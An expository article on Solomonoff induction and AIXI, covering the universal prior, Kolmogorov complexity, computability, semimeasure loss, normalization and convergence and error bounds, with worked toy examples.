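# Solomonoff induction and AIXI: prediction guarantees, Dutch books and logical omniscience

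## Degrees of belief, programs and complexity

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of observations will continue. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed it in the early 1960s. The method starts with every program a computer could run, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and predicts using the programs that agree with the observations so far. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a theoretical agent that chooses its actions using the same weighted programs.

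No physical computer can carry out Solomonoff induction or AIXI exactly, so researchers study them as standards for judging methods that can run. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an introductory dialogue, compares Solomonoff induction to the chess procedure that Claude Shannon published in 1950, which searches the whole tree of moves and countermoves. No machine was fast enough to run it, and the computer Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion until forty-seven years later, but Shannon had made clear what perfect play would be. The comparison is a little generous, because Shannon's search would finish given enough time, while parts of Solomonoff's calculation never finish.

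### Belief as probability

A probability here is a degree of belief, a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A bookmaker who offers odds of 3 to 1 on a horse gives it a probability of 0.25. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) points out that the bookmaker does not mean that the horse has won a quarter of its races. Two people with different evidence can both reason well and hold different degrees of belief. Each person's beliefs must still obey the axioms of probability, a requirement that philosophers call coherence. One common argument for coherence is the Dutch book, a set of bets that an incoherent bettor would accept but would lose money on whatever happened.

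The conditional probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Conditionalization is the rule that on observing A, and nothing more, a reasoner should replace each old probability P(B) with P(B | A).

Suppose a coin is either fair or bent, a bent coin lands heads three times in four, and nothing favours one hypothesis over the other, so each starts at 1/2. The coin lands heads. The probability of that result is 1/2 if the coin is fair and 3/4 if it is bent. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 1/4 and 3/8, which sum to 5/8. Dividing each product by that sum gives the new probabilities, 2/5 for fair and 3/5 for bent. After a second head, they are 4/13 and 9/13.

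| | Before any flip | After one head | After two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin is fair | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Coin is bent | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Next flip is heads | 0.625 | 0.65 | 0.673 |

The bottom row is the average of the two hypotheses' predictions, weighted by belief in each, so one can make a forecast without deciding which hypothesis is true. Dividing the probability of three heads in a row (35/128) by the probability of two (52/128) gives the same forecast, 35/52, or 0.673. Solomonoff's predictor also divides probabilities in this way, but they come from a different source.

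Conditionalization only rescales the weights that hypotheses already have, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Suppose the coin lands heads six times in ten. Neither hypothesis is true, but the fair one is closer, so after several thousand flips the reasoner will almost surely be close to certain that the coin is fair, and it will forecast 0.5 from then on. Bayesian guarantees therefore usually assume realizability, meaning that the process that generates the data is among the reasoner's hypotheses and has a prior weight above zero. Rathmanner and Hutter make this assumption explicitly when they set up their framework. Solomonoff made it easier to satisfy by admitting every hypothesis that a computer program can express.

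### Guessing the next symbol

Solomonoff needed to put all problems in one format so that one method could cover all those hypotheses. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) poses the problem of extending a very long sequence of symbols that contains all the available information. According to the abstract, "Almost all, if not all problems in induction can be put in this form." The sequence can be binary without loss of generality, because any finite alphabet can be encoded in zeros and ones.

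Forecasting the weather or share prices is already a matter of predicting how a sequence continues. Classification can be put in the same form. To sort email, one lists messages, each followed by its label, adds an unlabelled message at the end, and predicts the next item. Fitting a curve to data works the same way, with values of the function in place of labels. This approach leaves out the explicit theory. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that loss, arguing that decisions depend on predictions and not on the models behind them. Someone who wants to understand the planets, and not just predict their positions, may consider it a real loss.

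The sceptic in Arbital's dialogue complains instead that a programmer must divide the world into days and sunrises before turning "will the sun rise tomorrow?" into a row of ones, and that this is much of the work. The reply is to feed in raw data. A robot's camera with 1920 by 1080 pixels, 32 bits of colour and 60 frames a second produces about four billion bits a second, and finding the sunrise in them becomes part of the prediction problem. This answers the complaint, but only because the method assumes unlimited computing power. It also doesn't account for a robot changing what it sees next by turning its head. AIXI deals with sequences that depend on the predictor's own choices.

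Even with the format settled, data alone never determine the continuation. In his course slides *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter asks what follows 1, 2, 3, 4. The obvious answer is 5, but the polynomial i⁴ − 10i³ + 35i² − 49i + 24 also produces 1, 2, 3, 4 and then gives 29. Another of his examples is a run of digits beginning 14159265. Digit frequencies suggest that each digit has about a one in ten chance of coming next, but anyone who recognizes the decimals of π can name the next digit. In both cases people prefer the continuation with the simpler rule. The method needs a definition of "simpler" that does not depend on taste, and Solomonoff took one from the theory of computation.

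### Programs and the universal machine

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an abstract computer, now called a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. The Church–Turing thesis holds that for any calculation a person could do by following a fixed procedure, there is a Turing machine that can do it. An ordinary Turing machine does one job, but a universal machine can run any program written for any other computer. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states the exact condition that every machine T has a code, a string of bits, such that when the universal machine reads the code followed by an input, it produces what T would have produced from the input alone.

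Programs are strings of bits, and a Bayesian who treats them as hypotheses must give them weights with a finite total. A natural weight for a program of n bits is 2⁻ⁿ, the chance that n flips of a fair coin produce it. But there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so the weights for each length add up to 1, and the total over all lengths is infinite. According to Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff encountered this problem in his first report on the subject in 1960 and worked around it by further reducing the weights of long strings.

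The cleaner remedy is a prefix-free code, in which no program is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a code. A machine that reads 110010 from left to right can split it only into 110, 0 and 10, so it needs no marker to show where each program stops. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) explains the term as meaning that one can tell when a program ends. The weights of the four strings are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which sum to 1.

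If each n-bit program in a prefix-free code has weight 2⁻ⁿ, the weights add up to at most 1. This is the Kraft inequality. To see why it holds, suppose a fair coin is flipped forever. The chance that the flips begin with a given n-bit program is 2⁻ⁿ. They cannot begin with two different programs from the code, because one program would then be the beginning of the other, so the probabilities add up to at most 1. The Solomonoff prior uses these weights to share one unit of belief among infinitely many programs.

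### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine print x and stop:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

The program "print 0 a million times" produces a string of a million zeros. Most of the program would work for any number of zeros, and the number takes only 20 binary digits. The whole program should fit in a few hundred bits on any ordinary machine.

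Suppose a coin is flipped a million times and the results are recorded as a string of bits. A program can always contain the whole string and an instruction to print it, so K is at most slightly more than a million. It is very unlikely to be much less. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of a million bits but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁹⁹⁸⁰ programs shorter than 999,980 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a million has a description that saves more than twenty bits. K is a property of the string, not of the process that produced it, so if the coin happened to land tails every time, the record would be as simple as the string of zeros. The first million binary digits of π pass most statistical tests for randomness, yet they have low complexity because a short program can calculate them.

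Lengths of programs depend on the programming language, which threatens to bring taste back in. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The proof uses an interpreter, a program that makes U simulate V. Putting the interpreter in front of V's shortest program for x gives a program that makes U print x. U's shortest program for x is therefore longer than V's by at most the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. Exchanging U and V gives the bound in the other direction.

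How much the theorem helps depends on the size of c. If the interpreter takes a thousand bits, changing machines hardly matters for a string with a complexity of a million, but it can reverse any comparison between strings whose complexities are about twenty. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string, one can build a universal machine on which its complexity is 1. They regard such machines as a philosophical nuisance and assume a "natural" machine without built-in favourites, but admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural". The theorem gives K a meaning for long strings and in the limit, but does not determine which of two short hypotheses is simpler.

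### What a computer can approximate

No program can compute K. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds n. That program needs only a fixed number of bits plus the few it takes to write n down, so for a large enough n it is shorter than n bits. This is a contradiction, because a string whose complexity exceeds n cannot be printed by a program shorter than n bits.

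An algorithm can still approach K(x) by running in parallel all programs shorter than the shortest one known to produce x, and recording any that print x and stop. The shortest length found can only fall, and it eventually reaches K(x) and stays there. We can't tell when this has happened, because a shorter program may still be running and there is no general test for whether it will ever stop. A quantity is limit computable if an algorithm can produce guesses that eventually settle on it, even if we can't tell when they have. For a quantity with infinitely many decimals, settling means that the guesses come as close as one likes and remain close. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) classifies K as limit computable.

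A quantity is lower semicomputable if an algorithm can approximate it from below without ever knowing how close it is. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) defines a function f as lower semicomputable if there is a computable function φ(x, k) that approaches f(x) as k increases and never falls as k grows. The most important example for Solomonoff induction is the probability that a universal machine fed with coin flips prints output beginning with x. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes an algorithm that approximates this probability by running all programs in parallel and adding 2⁻ⁿ to a total each time an n-bit program finishes printing x. The total never falls and never exceeds the true probability.

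Everything lower semicomputable is also limit computable, but the reverse is not true. Solomonoff's forecasts are limit computable, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows, but the 2015 paper proves that they are not lower semicomputable. A forecast is one probability divided by another, and if the estimates of both rise at unknown rates, their ratio can rise or fall. Someone who stopped the calculation early would not know whether the forecast for the next symbol was too high or too low.

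### From Dartmouth to AIXI

Solomonoff had discussed induction at the University of Chicago with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to derive probabilities from logic. At the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, Solomonoff raised the problem of how to continue a sequence given its opening. Gács and Vitányi relate that John McCarthy, one of the organizers, replied that a machine which produced the opening and then carried on would surely extrapolate it reasonably, and the discussion ended there. McCarthy did not specify which machine to trust when many produce the same opening. Solomonoff's solution is to weight programs by length.

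Solomonoff set out the theory in a two-part paper in 1964, acknowledging in the abstract that it contained few rigorous results. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov independently reached the same notion of complexity at about that time. He later acknowledged Solomonoff's work, but the notion is still called "Kolmogorov complexity". Zvonkin and Levin (1970), in *The complexity of finite objects and the development of the concepts*, supplied the firmer mathematical framework that later work uses. Levin also repaired a flaw in Solomonoff's definition of the prior, according to *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors*. The central theorem, which Solomonoff published in 1978, is that if a computable probability distribution generates the data, the sum of the predictor's expected squared errors over all time is finite.

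In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter combined this predictor with decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, to create the agent now called AIXI. He said its major drawback was that it is uncomputable. His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* followed in 2005.

Three claims about Solomonoff's reasoner need examining. The first is that it learns, in the sense that its forecasts approach the true probabilities for any source that a program can describe. The second is that no bookmaker can Dutch-book it, because its beliefs obey the probability axioms. The third is that it is logically omniscient, meaning that, unlike any human mathematician, it is certain of every logical truth and knows every consequence of what it believes.

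## How Solomonoff's prior is built and updated

All three claims concern forecasts that come from a single function, M, which gives every finite string of bits a probability.

### Coin flips as programs

A program counts towards the Kolmogorov complexity K only if it prints its string and stops. A sequence of observations has no fixed end, so M is defined with a slightly different machine, called a monotone machine, which may go on printing forever. It reads its input and writes its output from left to right without erasing anything, so more input can extend the output but never change what is already written. Levin called such a procedure a "process" in his 1971 thesis, published in English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010).

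Now let a fair coin decide every input bit of a universal monotone machine. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, writes this as a sum over programs:

M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

A program p is minimal for x if the machine has read exactly p when it writes the last bit of x. Without this restriction, the sum would count the same flips many times, because adding bits to the end of a program that prints x gives another program that prints x.

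A machine with only four programs is enough to show the arithmetic.

| Flips begin with | What the machine prints | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | zeros forever | 1/4 |
| 010 | 0101... forever | 1/8 |
| 011 | a copy of all later flips (a fair coin) | 1/8 |
| 100 | 00 and then nothing | 1/8 |

If the flips begin any other way, which has probability 3/8, the machine prints nothing. This machine is far from universal, but M works the same way on a machine with infinitely many programs.

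Three minimal programs produce output that begins with 00. They are the two-bit program for all zeros, the three-bit program that prints 00 and then prints nothing more, and the five-bit program 01100, which is the copying instruction followed by two zeros to copy. So M(00) = 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/32 = 13/32.

### The same prior as a weighted mixture

Levin's construction averages probability assignments instead of adding up programs. It uses semimeasures, which are probability-like assignments in which the chances of a string's continuations may add up to less than the chance of the string. Levin showed that an algorithm can list all the lower semicomputable ones, with some repetitions, as ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on. Give each a positive weight, with a total of at most 1, and take the average:

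M(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + ...

A common choice, also used in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), is to set wᵢ to 2^(−K(i)), where K(i) is the complexity of the number i. By the Kraft inequality, these weights sum to at most 1.

In the toy example, "all zeros" gives 00 a probability of 1, "alternate" gives it 0, the fair coin gives it 1/4, and "00 and then nothing" gives it 1. The weighted sum is 1/4 + 0 + 1/32 + 1/8, which is 13/32 again. The two calculations differ only in how they handle the coin, since the copied bits make the program longer in the sum over programs but are chance events within one hypothesis in the mixture.

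Researchers had long known that the coin-flip and mixture definitions agree up to constant factors. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that the two definitions produce exactly the same set of functions, apart from the value at the empty string. Every program on their universal machine consists of a code for some machine Tᵢ followed by an input for Tᵢ, so grouping the programs by code turns a coin-flip prior into a mixture in which the weight of Tᵢ is 2 to the power of minus the length of its code.

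One can build a universal machine whose coin-flip prior is a given mixture by assigning code strings to each machine Tᵢ according to its weight wᵢ. An algorithm approximates wᵢ from below and, whenever the estimate rises, assigns Tᵢ new code strings whose total probability equals the increase. For a weight of 3/8, Tᵢ could receive one two-bit code and one three-bit code (1/4 + 1/8). The codes cannot run out because the weights total at most 1.

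By the theorem, the mixture with weights 2^(−K(i)) is the coin-flip prior of some universal machine, but not necessarily of the machine used to define K. For that machine, the two recipes are only guaranteed to agree up to a constant factor. The exact match does not hold for the empty string, which has coin-flip probability 1 because every output begins with it, while the mixture in the toy example gives it 5/8.

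### Dominance in one line

Dropping terms from a sum of non-negative numbers cannot make it larger. So for every semimeasure νⱼ on the list and every string x,

M(x) ≥ wⱼνⱼ(x)

This property, called dominance, means that M gives every string at least a certain fraction of the probability that νⱼ gives it, and that fraction is the same for all strings, however long. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* shows that the same bound follows from the coin-flip definition. The flips produce the code of a machine T with probability 2^(−length of the code), and the universal machine then behaves like T.

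In the toy example the fair coin has weight 1/8, so M gives every string of n bits at least 2⁻ⁿ/8 and therefore dominates the fair coin. The fair coin does not dominate M, because M gives a string of n zeros at least 1/4 for every n, while the fair coin gives it 2⁻ⁿ, which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of 1/4. The proof that M's predictions converge to the true probabilities requires only that M dominate the true distribution.

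### Why silent programs have to stay in

A program that prints 00 and then nothing seems a poor hypothesis about a sequence that never ends. Excluding such programs would mean admitting only those that print forever, or do so with probability 1 if they use random bits. No algorithm can pick these out, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, again because there is no general test for whether a program will stop. For any program q, we can write a second program that prints a zero after each step of q's calculation and stops printing if q stops. The second program prints forever exactly when q never stops, so a test for printing forever would also be a test for stopping.

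One might still hope for an indirect way to list all the computable measures, the assignments that lose no probability. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, rules this out with an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam first used against Carnap in 1963:

1. Suppose an algorithm could list all the computable measures. It could then also compute a weighted mixture of them.
2. Build a sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which the mixture gives a probability of at most 1/2. The mixture then gives the first n symbols a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ.
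3. This sequence is computable, so one measure on the list gives it probability 1. By dominance, the mixture's probability for the first n symbols never falls below that measure's weight.
4. For large n, steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so there is no such list.

Semimeasures avoid the contradiction because an algorithm can list all monotone machines, including those that stop producing output. The mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures is also lower semicomputable, so it is one of the semimeasures in the mixture. Hutter compared seven classes of measures and semimeasures, and the lower semicomputable semimeasures were the largest class that a limit-computable function can dominate.

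The restriction applies only to algorithms, so a mixture over the computable measures alone is still mathematically well defined, and it loses no probability. Solomonoff included this mixture among his 1964 proposals and noted that it was not computable. Sterkenburg asks why anyone who has given up on computing the predictor should prefer M to this simpler mixture. An algorithm can approximate M from below, but it cannot do the same for M's forecasts, which are the purpose of a predictor.

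### Updating on what has been observed

After observing x, the forecast for the next symbol a is

M(a | x) = M(xa) / M(x)

As with the bent coin, giving each hypothesis νᵢ the new weight wᵢνᵢ(x)/M(x) and taking the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts gives the same number. Observing zeros changes the toy prior as follows.

| | Before any data | After 0 | After 00 | After 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
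| Weight of "all zeros" | 1/4 | 4/9 | 8/13 | 16/17 |
| Weight of "alternate" | 1/8 | 2/9 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight of "fair coin" | 1/8 | 1/9 | 1/13 | 1/17 |
| Weight of "00 and then nothing" | 1/8 | 2/9 | 4/13 | 0 |
| Forecast for 0 | 9/16 | 13/18 | 17/26 | 33/34 |
| Forecast for 1 | 1/16 | 5/18 | 1/26 | 1/34 |
| Lost | 6/16 | 0 | 8/26 | 0 |

The second 0 refutes "alternate", whose weight drops to zero. The fair coin survives but loses weight relative to "all zeros", because it gave each zero a probability of only 1/2. "All zeros" and "00 and then nothing" predicted the first two symbols equally well, so their weights stay in a 2 to 1 ratio until a third symbol arrives and refutes the latter. If the third symbol had been 1, only the fair coin would have survived, and the next forecast would have been 1/2 for each symbol. On a universal machine, infinitely many programs fit any finite string, so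 updating never leaves just one.

### The probability that goes missing

After 00 the two forecasts add up to 18/26. The remaining 8/26 belongs to the program that has nothing more to print. Wyeth and Hutter define the semimeasure loss at x as

L(x) = M(x) − M(x0) − M(x1)

In the toy example, L(00) = 13/32 − 17/64 − 1/64 = 1/8, the original weight of the silent program. Dividing this by M(00) gives the 8/26.

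The toy prior loses nothing after 0 or after 000, but on a universal machine some probability goes missing after every string. Wood and colleagues prove this by construction. Let x have n bits, and take a short program that reads the number n, runs whatever program follows until n bits have come out, and then stops. Putting this program and a code for n in front of any program for x produces x and nothing more. So for some positive constant c that does not depend on x,

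L(x) / M(x) ≥ c · 2^(−K(n))

For most lengths n, K(n) is slightly more than log₂ n, so this minimum loss shrinks a little faster than 1/n. The loss is larger at lengths with a short description, such as powers of two.

The simplest way to interpret the loss is as the probability that the sequence ends. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) samples from a semimeasure in this way, adding symbols with the forecast probabilities and stopping with the remaining probability. Wyeth and Hutter show that this interpretation is consistent, because a semimeasure that gives the empty string probability 1 corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability measure over finite and infinite sequences together. Under that measure, L(x) is the probability that the sequence is exactly x. In the toy example, there is a 1/8 chance that the whole sequence is 00.

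Sterkenburg objects that if the data could really end, the ending could be encoded in the sequence like any other observation. The loss arises because the class must be one that an algorithm can list, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the loss tends to match a real chance of ending. They also consider treating it as complete ignorance about what comes next. The missing 8/26 could then be split between the two symbols in any proportion, so the probability of a third zero could be anything from 17/26 to 25/26. The interpretation of the loss also matters for betting, because prices that don't add up to 1 can be exploited.

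### Normalization

Solomonoff preferred to remove the loss by scaling up the forecasts until they add up to 1. His normalized prior starts with M_norm(empty string) = 1 and continues, for each symbol a, with

M_norm(xa) = M_norm(x) · M(xa) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

After 00, normalization turns 17/26 and 1/26 into 17/18 and 1/18. The denominator is never larger than M(x), so each step multiplies M_norm by at least as much as it multiplies M. M_norm(x) is therefore never smaller than M(x), and normalization preserves dominance. In the toy example, M_norm(00) is 13/20, while M(00) is 13/32. However, Hutter notes that, unlike M, M_norm is not lower semicomputable, though it is still limit computable.

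Another way to normalize is the measure mixture, which *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) attributes to Péter Gács. It removes the contribution of every program whose output is finite, then multiplies what remains by a constant. In the toy example, this means deleting "00 and then nothing" from the start. After 00, both methods give another zero a probability of 17/18. After a single 0, Solomonoff's method gives 13/18 and the measure mixture gives 9/14, because Solomonoff's method includes the deleted program until its output ends.

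The choice between M and M_norm rarely affects results about prediction. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) found an exception in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*. They studied sequences in which every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits can be anything, including bits that follow no computable rule. They proved that the probability M_norm assigns to the correct even-numbered bit approaches 1 on every such sequence, but that the probability M assigns fails to do so on some of them. M falls short on those sequences because the share of probability lost does not shrink to zero, not because it favours the wrong symbol. Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge that Solomonoff's normalization is not unique, but consider it the most attractive.

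### Occam and Epicurus

Epicurus held that one should keep every theory consistent with the observations. Occam's razor, as Rathmanner and Hutter state it, advises keeping only the simplest, so the two rules conflict if taken literally. M combines them by keeping every program that fits the data and giving shorter ones more weight. In the toy prior, three hypotheses remain after observing 00, but "all zeros", which has the shortest program, has 8/13 of the weight. On a universal machine, the shortest programs contribute most of the sum, so M(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)) and simple strings have high probability.

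It is open to dispute how much Solomonoff's prior has to do with simplicity. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) shows that the machine's input bits need not come from a fair coin. Any computable source that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability yields exactly the same set of priors as the universal machine varies. If the source produces 0 nine times in ten, the program 0000 has a weight of about 0.66 and 1111 has a weight of 0.0001, so length no longer determines weight. Yet each resulting prior is also the fair-coin prior of some other universal machine.

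Sterkenburg concludes that dominance explains why the predictor succeeds, and doubts that Occam's razor adds anything to the explanation. One reason to favor short programs survives this objection. Because the weights add up to at most 1, only finitely many hypotheses can have weights above any given positive level, so the weights must approach zero as the programs get longer. But the same is true along any other ordering of the hypotheses, even one unrelated to simplicity.

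### Which dominant semimeasures are mixtures

Every universal mixture, meaning a mixture with positive weight on all lower semicomputable semimeasures, is dominant. The converse is false. Wood and colleagues start with any dominant, lower semicomputable semimeasure, change the probabilities of the one-bit strings 0 and 1 to 1/2 each, and halve the probability of every longer string. The result is still dominant, with constants at worst half as large, but it is not a universal mixture because it loses no probability before the first symbol. A universal mixture must lose some there, since it gives positive weight to semimeasures that may never produce a symbol.

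*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026), a preprint from August 2026, extended this result to mixtures of mixtures. Young wanted a version of Solomonoff's method that learns from a collection of separate sequences, so he placed a second prior over the Solomonoff priors of all universal machines. Earlier sequences could then shift weight from one machine to another. The averages of universal mixtures are exactly the universal mixtures, which are exactly the Solomonoff priors, so they still leave out dominant semimeasures like the altered one above.

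Half of the proof is short. An average that includes even one universal mixture gives positive weight to every lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it is a universal mixture too. For the other half, take any universal mixture ξ and any average c of universal mixtures. Since c is lower semicomputable, it is one of the hypotheses in ξ. Remove part of its weight, an amount d, and divide all the weights by 1 − d. They are all still positive, so the result is another universal mixture, ξ′, and

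ξ = (1 − d)ξ′ + d·c

The right-hand side is an average of universal mixtures, as required. Averaging over all universal machines does not avoid the need to choose one, because Young's theorem implies that the average is the prior of another universal machine, and someone still has to choose the weights.

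## What the prior guarantees about prediction

Solomonoff's 1978 theorem bounds the expected sum of M's squared errors by the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. An error is the difference between M's forecast for a symbol and the symbol's true probability. The proof uses only dominance and some algebra with logarithms.

### The convergence theorem

Let μ be the true measure and K(μ) the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Because μ is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, with weight 2^(−K(μ)), dominance gives for every string x

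M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x)

For the coin-flip prior of a particular machine, the same inequality holds with a constant added to K(μ). The examples below omit the constant.

The proof uses relative entropy to measure the gap between forecasts. To calculate it, one divides each outcome's true probability by its forecast probability, takes the natural logarithm, and averages the results, weighted by the true probabilities. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* gives the proof for the normalized prior, but it also works for M.

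The first step bounds the total. By dominance, μ(x)/M(x) is at most 2^(K(μ)) for every string, so its logarithm is at most K(μ) ln 2. An average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it, so for strings of any length n

D_n = sum over all x of length n of μ(x) ln(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ K(μ) ln 2

The second step splits D_n into single predictions. The probability of a string is the probability of its first symbol, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. This chain rule holds for both μ and M, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. So D_n is the expected sum of n one-step relative entropies, each comparing the two forecasts for one symbol. (If M gives the empty string a probability below 1, D_n also contains a positive term for that, and dropping the term leaves the bound valid.)

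The third step turns each relative entropy into a squared error. Suppose the next symbol is 1 with true probability y, and M forecasts z. Then

y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − z)) ≥ 2(y − z)²

The left side minus the right side is zero at z = y, and its slope in z is (z − y) · (1/(z(1 − z)) − 4). Since z(1 − z) is at most 1/4, the second factor is never negative, so the difference falls until z reaches y and rises afterwards, which means it is never below zero. M may give 0 a probability smaller than 1 − z, because its probabilities for 0 and 1 can sum to less than 1, but this only makes the left side larger.

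Adding up all the steps gives the theorem:

expected sum over all t of (M(1 | x) − μ(1 | x))² ≤ ½ K(μ) ln 2

where x is the string observed before step t. A sum with a finite expected value is finite with probability 1, and the terms of a finite sum of squares must approach zero. So with μ-probability 1, M's forecasts converge to the true probabilities.

Some papers give a bound twice as large. In *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, Chernov and Hutter (2005) add the squared errors for the symbols 0 and 1, and the total is at most K(μ) ln 2. The two errors are equal when the forecasts for the two symbols add up to 1, so the two bounds are equivalent in that case.

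If the shortest program for μ is 100 bits long, the expected total of the squared errors is at most 34.7 for one symbol and 69.3 for both symbols together. A forecast that misses the true probability by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the one-symbol total, so the expected number of such forecasts in the whole infinite sequence is at most about 3,470.

An expected value of 3,470 misses would still allow a one in ten chance of nearly 35,000. Hutter and Muchnik (2007) proved in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* that large overruns are much less likely than this. They measured each miss by the Hellinger distance, the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the two forecasters' probabilities. For K(μ) = 100, the expected number of steps at which this distance is 0.01 or more is at most about 6,930. The chance of 8,930 or more such misses is below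 one in 20,000, and the upper bound on the chance falls exponentially as the number of misses grows.

### Sequences without chance

If μ gives probability 1 to a single infinite sequence, M gives the true next symbol a probability of one half or less at most K(μ) times. Each such prediction at least halves the probability M assigns to the sequence so far. That probability starts at 1 and, by dominance, never drops below 2^(−K(μ)), so it can halve at most K(μ) times. If a 100-bit program computes μ, there are at most 100 such predictions.

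Chernov and Hutter derive a related limit on the total shortfall, which is the sum of the amounts by which the forecasts for the true symbol fall short of 1. This sum is at most K(μ) ln 2, or 69.3 in this case. Under the toy prior, when the sequence is all zeros, the forecasts for the next zero are 9/16, 13/18, 17/26, 33/34 and so on. The product of the first n forecasts is M's probability for n zeros, which approaches 1/4, the prior weight of "all zeros". Because the product never falls below 1/4, the forecasts must approach 1 quickly enough to keep the total shortfall within ln 4, or 1.39. The actual total is about 1.12.

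For binary sequences, Chernov and Hutter regard an error count of about K(μ) as the best one can expect, because each symbol can reveal at most one bit about the source. With a larger alphabet, this count can be far too high. In their example, each symbol is an image of 512 by 512 pixels with 256³ possible colours, and the same image repeats forever. A typical image of this kind has a complexity of about 6.3 million bits, so Solomonoff's bound allows millions of errors, although any sensible method would predict the same image after a few repetitions.

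Their remedy is a bound on future errors alone. After l symbols x, the expected relative entropy of all later forecasts is at most

(K(μ | x) + K(l)) ln 2 + a constant

K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ when given x as input. Once x includes one copy of the image, a short program can compute the rest of the sequence from it, so the bound falls from millions to a constant.

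### Errors compared with a predictor that knows the truth

When chance is involved, even a predictor that knows μ will make errors forever, so the useful measure is how many more errors M makes. Hutter points out that Solomonoff's theorem does not bound this number. If M's excess chance of error at step n were 1/n, the squares of these excesses would have a finite sum, but the expected number of excess errors would be infinite.

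Hutter compared predictors that guess at random in proportion to their forecasts, so that a predictor giving 1 a probability of 0.7 guesses 1 seven times in ten. Let E be the expected number of errors of the predictor that knows μ, over any number of steps, and write H for the total relative entropy, which is at most K(μ) ln 2. He proved that Solomonoff's predictor makes fewer than

H + √(2EH)

additional errors in expectation. For a source with K(μ) = 100 the limits are as follows.

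| Expected errors when μ is known | Most extra errors | Extra errors as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | – |
| 100 | 187 | 187% |
| 10,000 | 1,247 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 11,843 | 1.2% |

The number of extra errors may grow without limit, but it grows only with the square root of the number of unavoidable errors, so the ratio of total errors to unavoidable errors approaches 1.

Guessing each symbol with its forecast probability is a poor strategy. For a coin that lands heads three times in four, it gives an error rate of 3/8, while always guessing heads gives 1/4. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* therefore also treats predictors that always choose the likelier symbol. The general bound is similar, with an excess of at most 2H + 2√(2EH). If the true probabilities always stay at least ε from one half, the bound is much tighter, and the expected excess is at most H/ε over the whole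 infinite sequence. For the coin that lands heads three times in four, ε is 1/4, so with a source of K(μ) = 100, M would make at most 277 extra errors in expectation. When the true probabilities are near one half, M may often choose the less likely symbol, but each such choice adds little to the expected number of errors.

The same reasoning covers decisions with other stakes. Suppose a forecaster decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella, and each combination of choice and weather has a loss between 0 and 1. Each day, a forecaster who uses M and one who knows μ may differ in expected loss. According to Chernov and Hutter, the squares of these differences, summed over all days, have an expected total of at most 2K(μ) ln 2. The difference therefore approaches zero.

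### Merging of opinions

These bounds concern the next symbol. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins covers predictions about the further future, such as whether a 1 will ever appear again, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* applies it to M.

Let P be the true measure and Q the reasoner's. Q merges weakly with P if, for any fixed d, the largest gap between their probabilities for events that concern only the next d symbols approaches zero as data accumulate, with P-probability 1. Strong merging requires the same for all events, including those that no finite amount of data can decide, such as the event that the long-run frequency of heads is 2/3.

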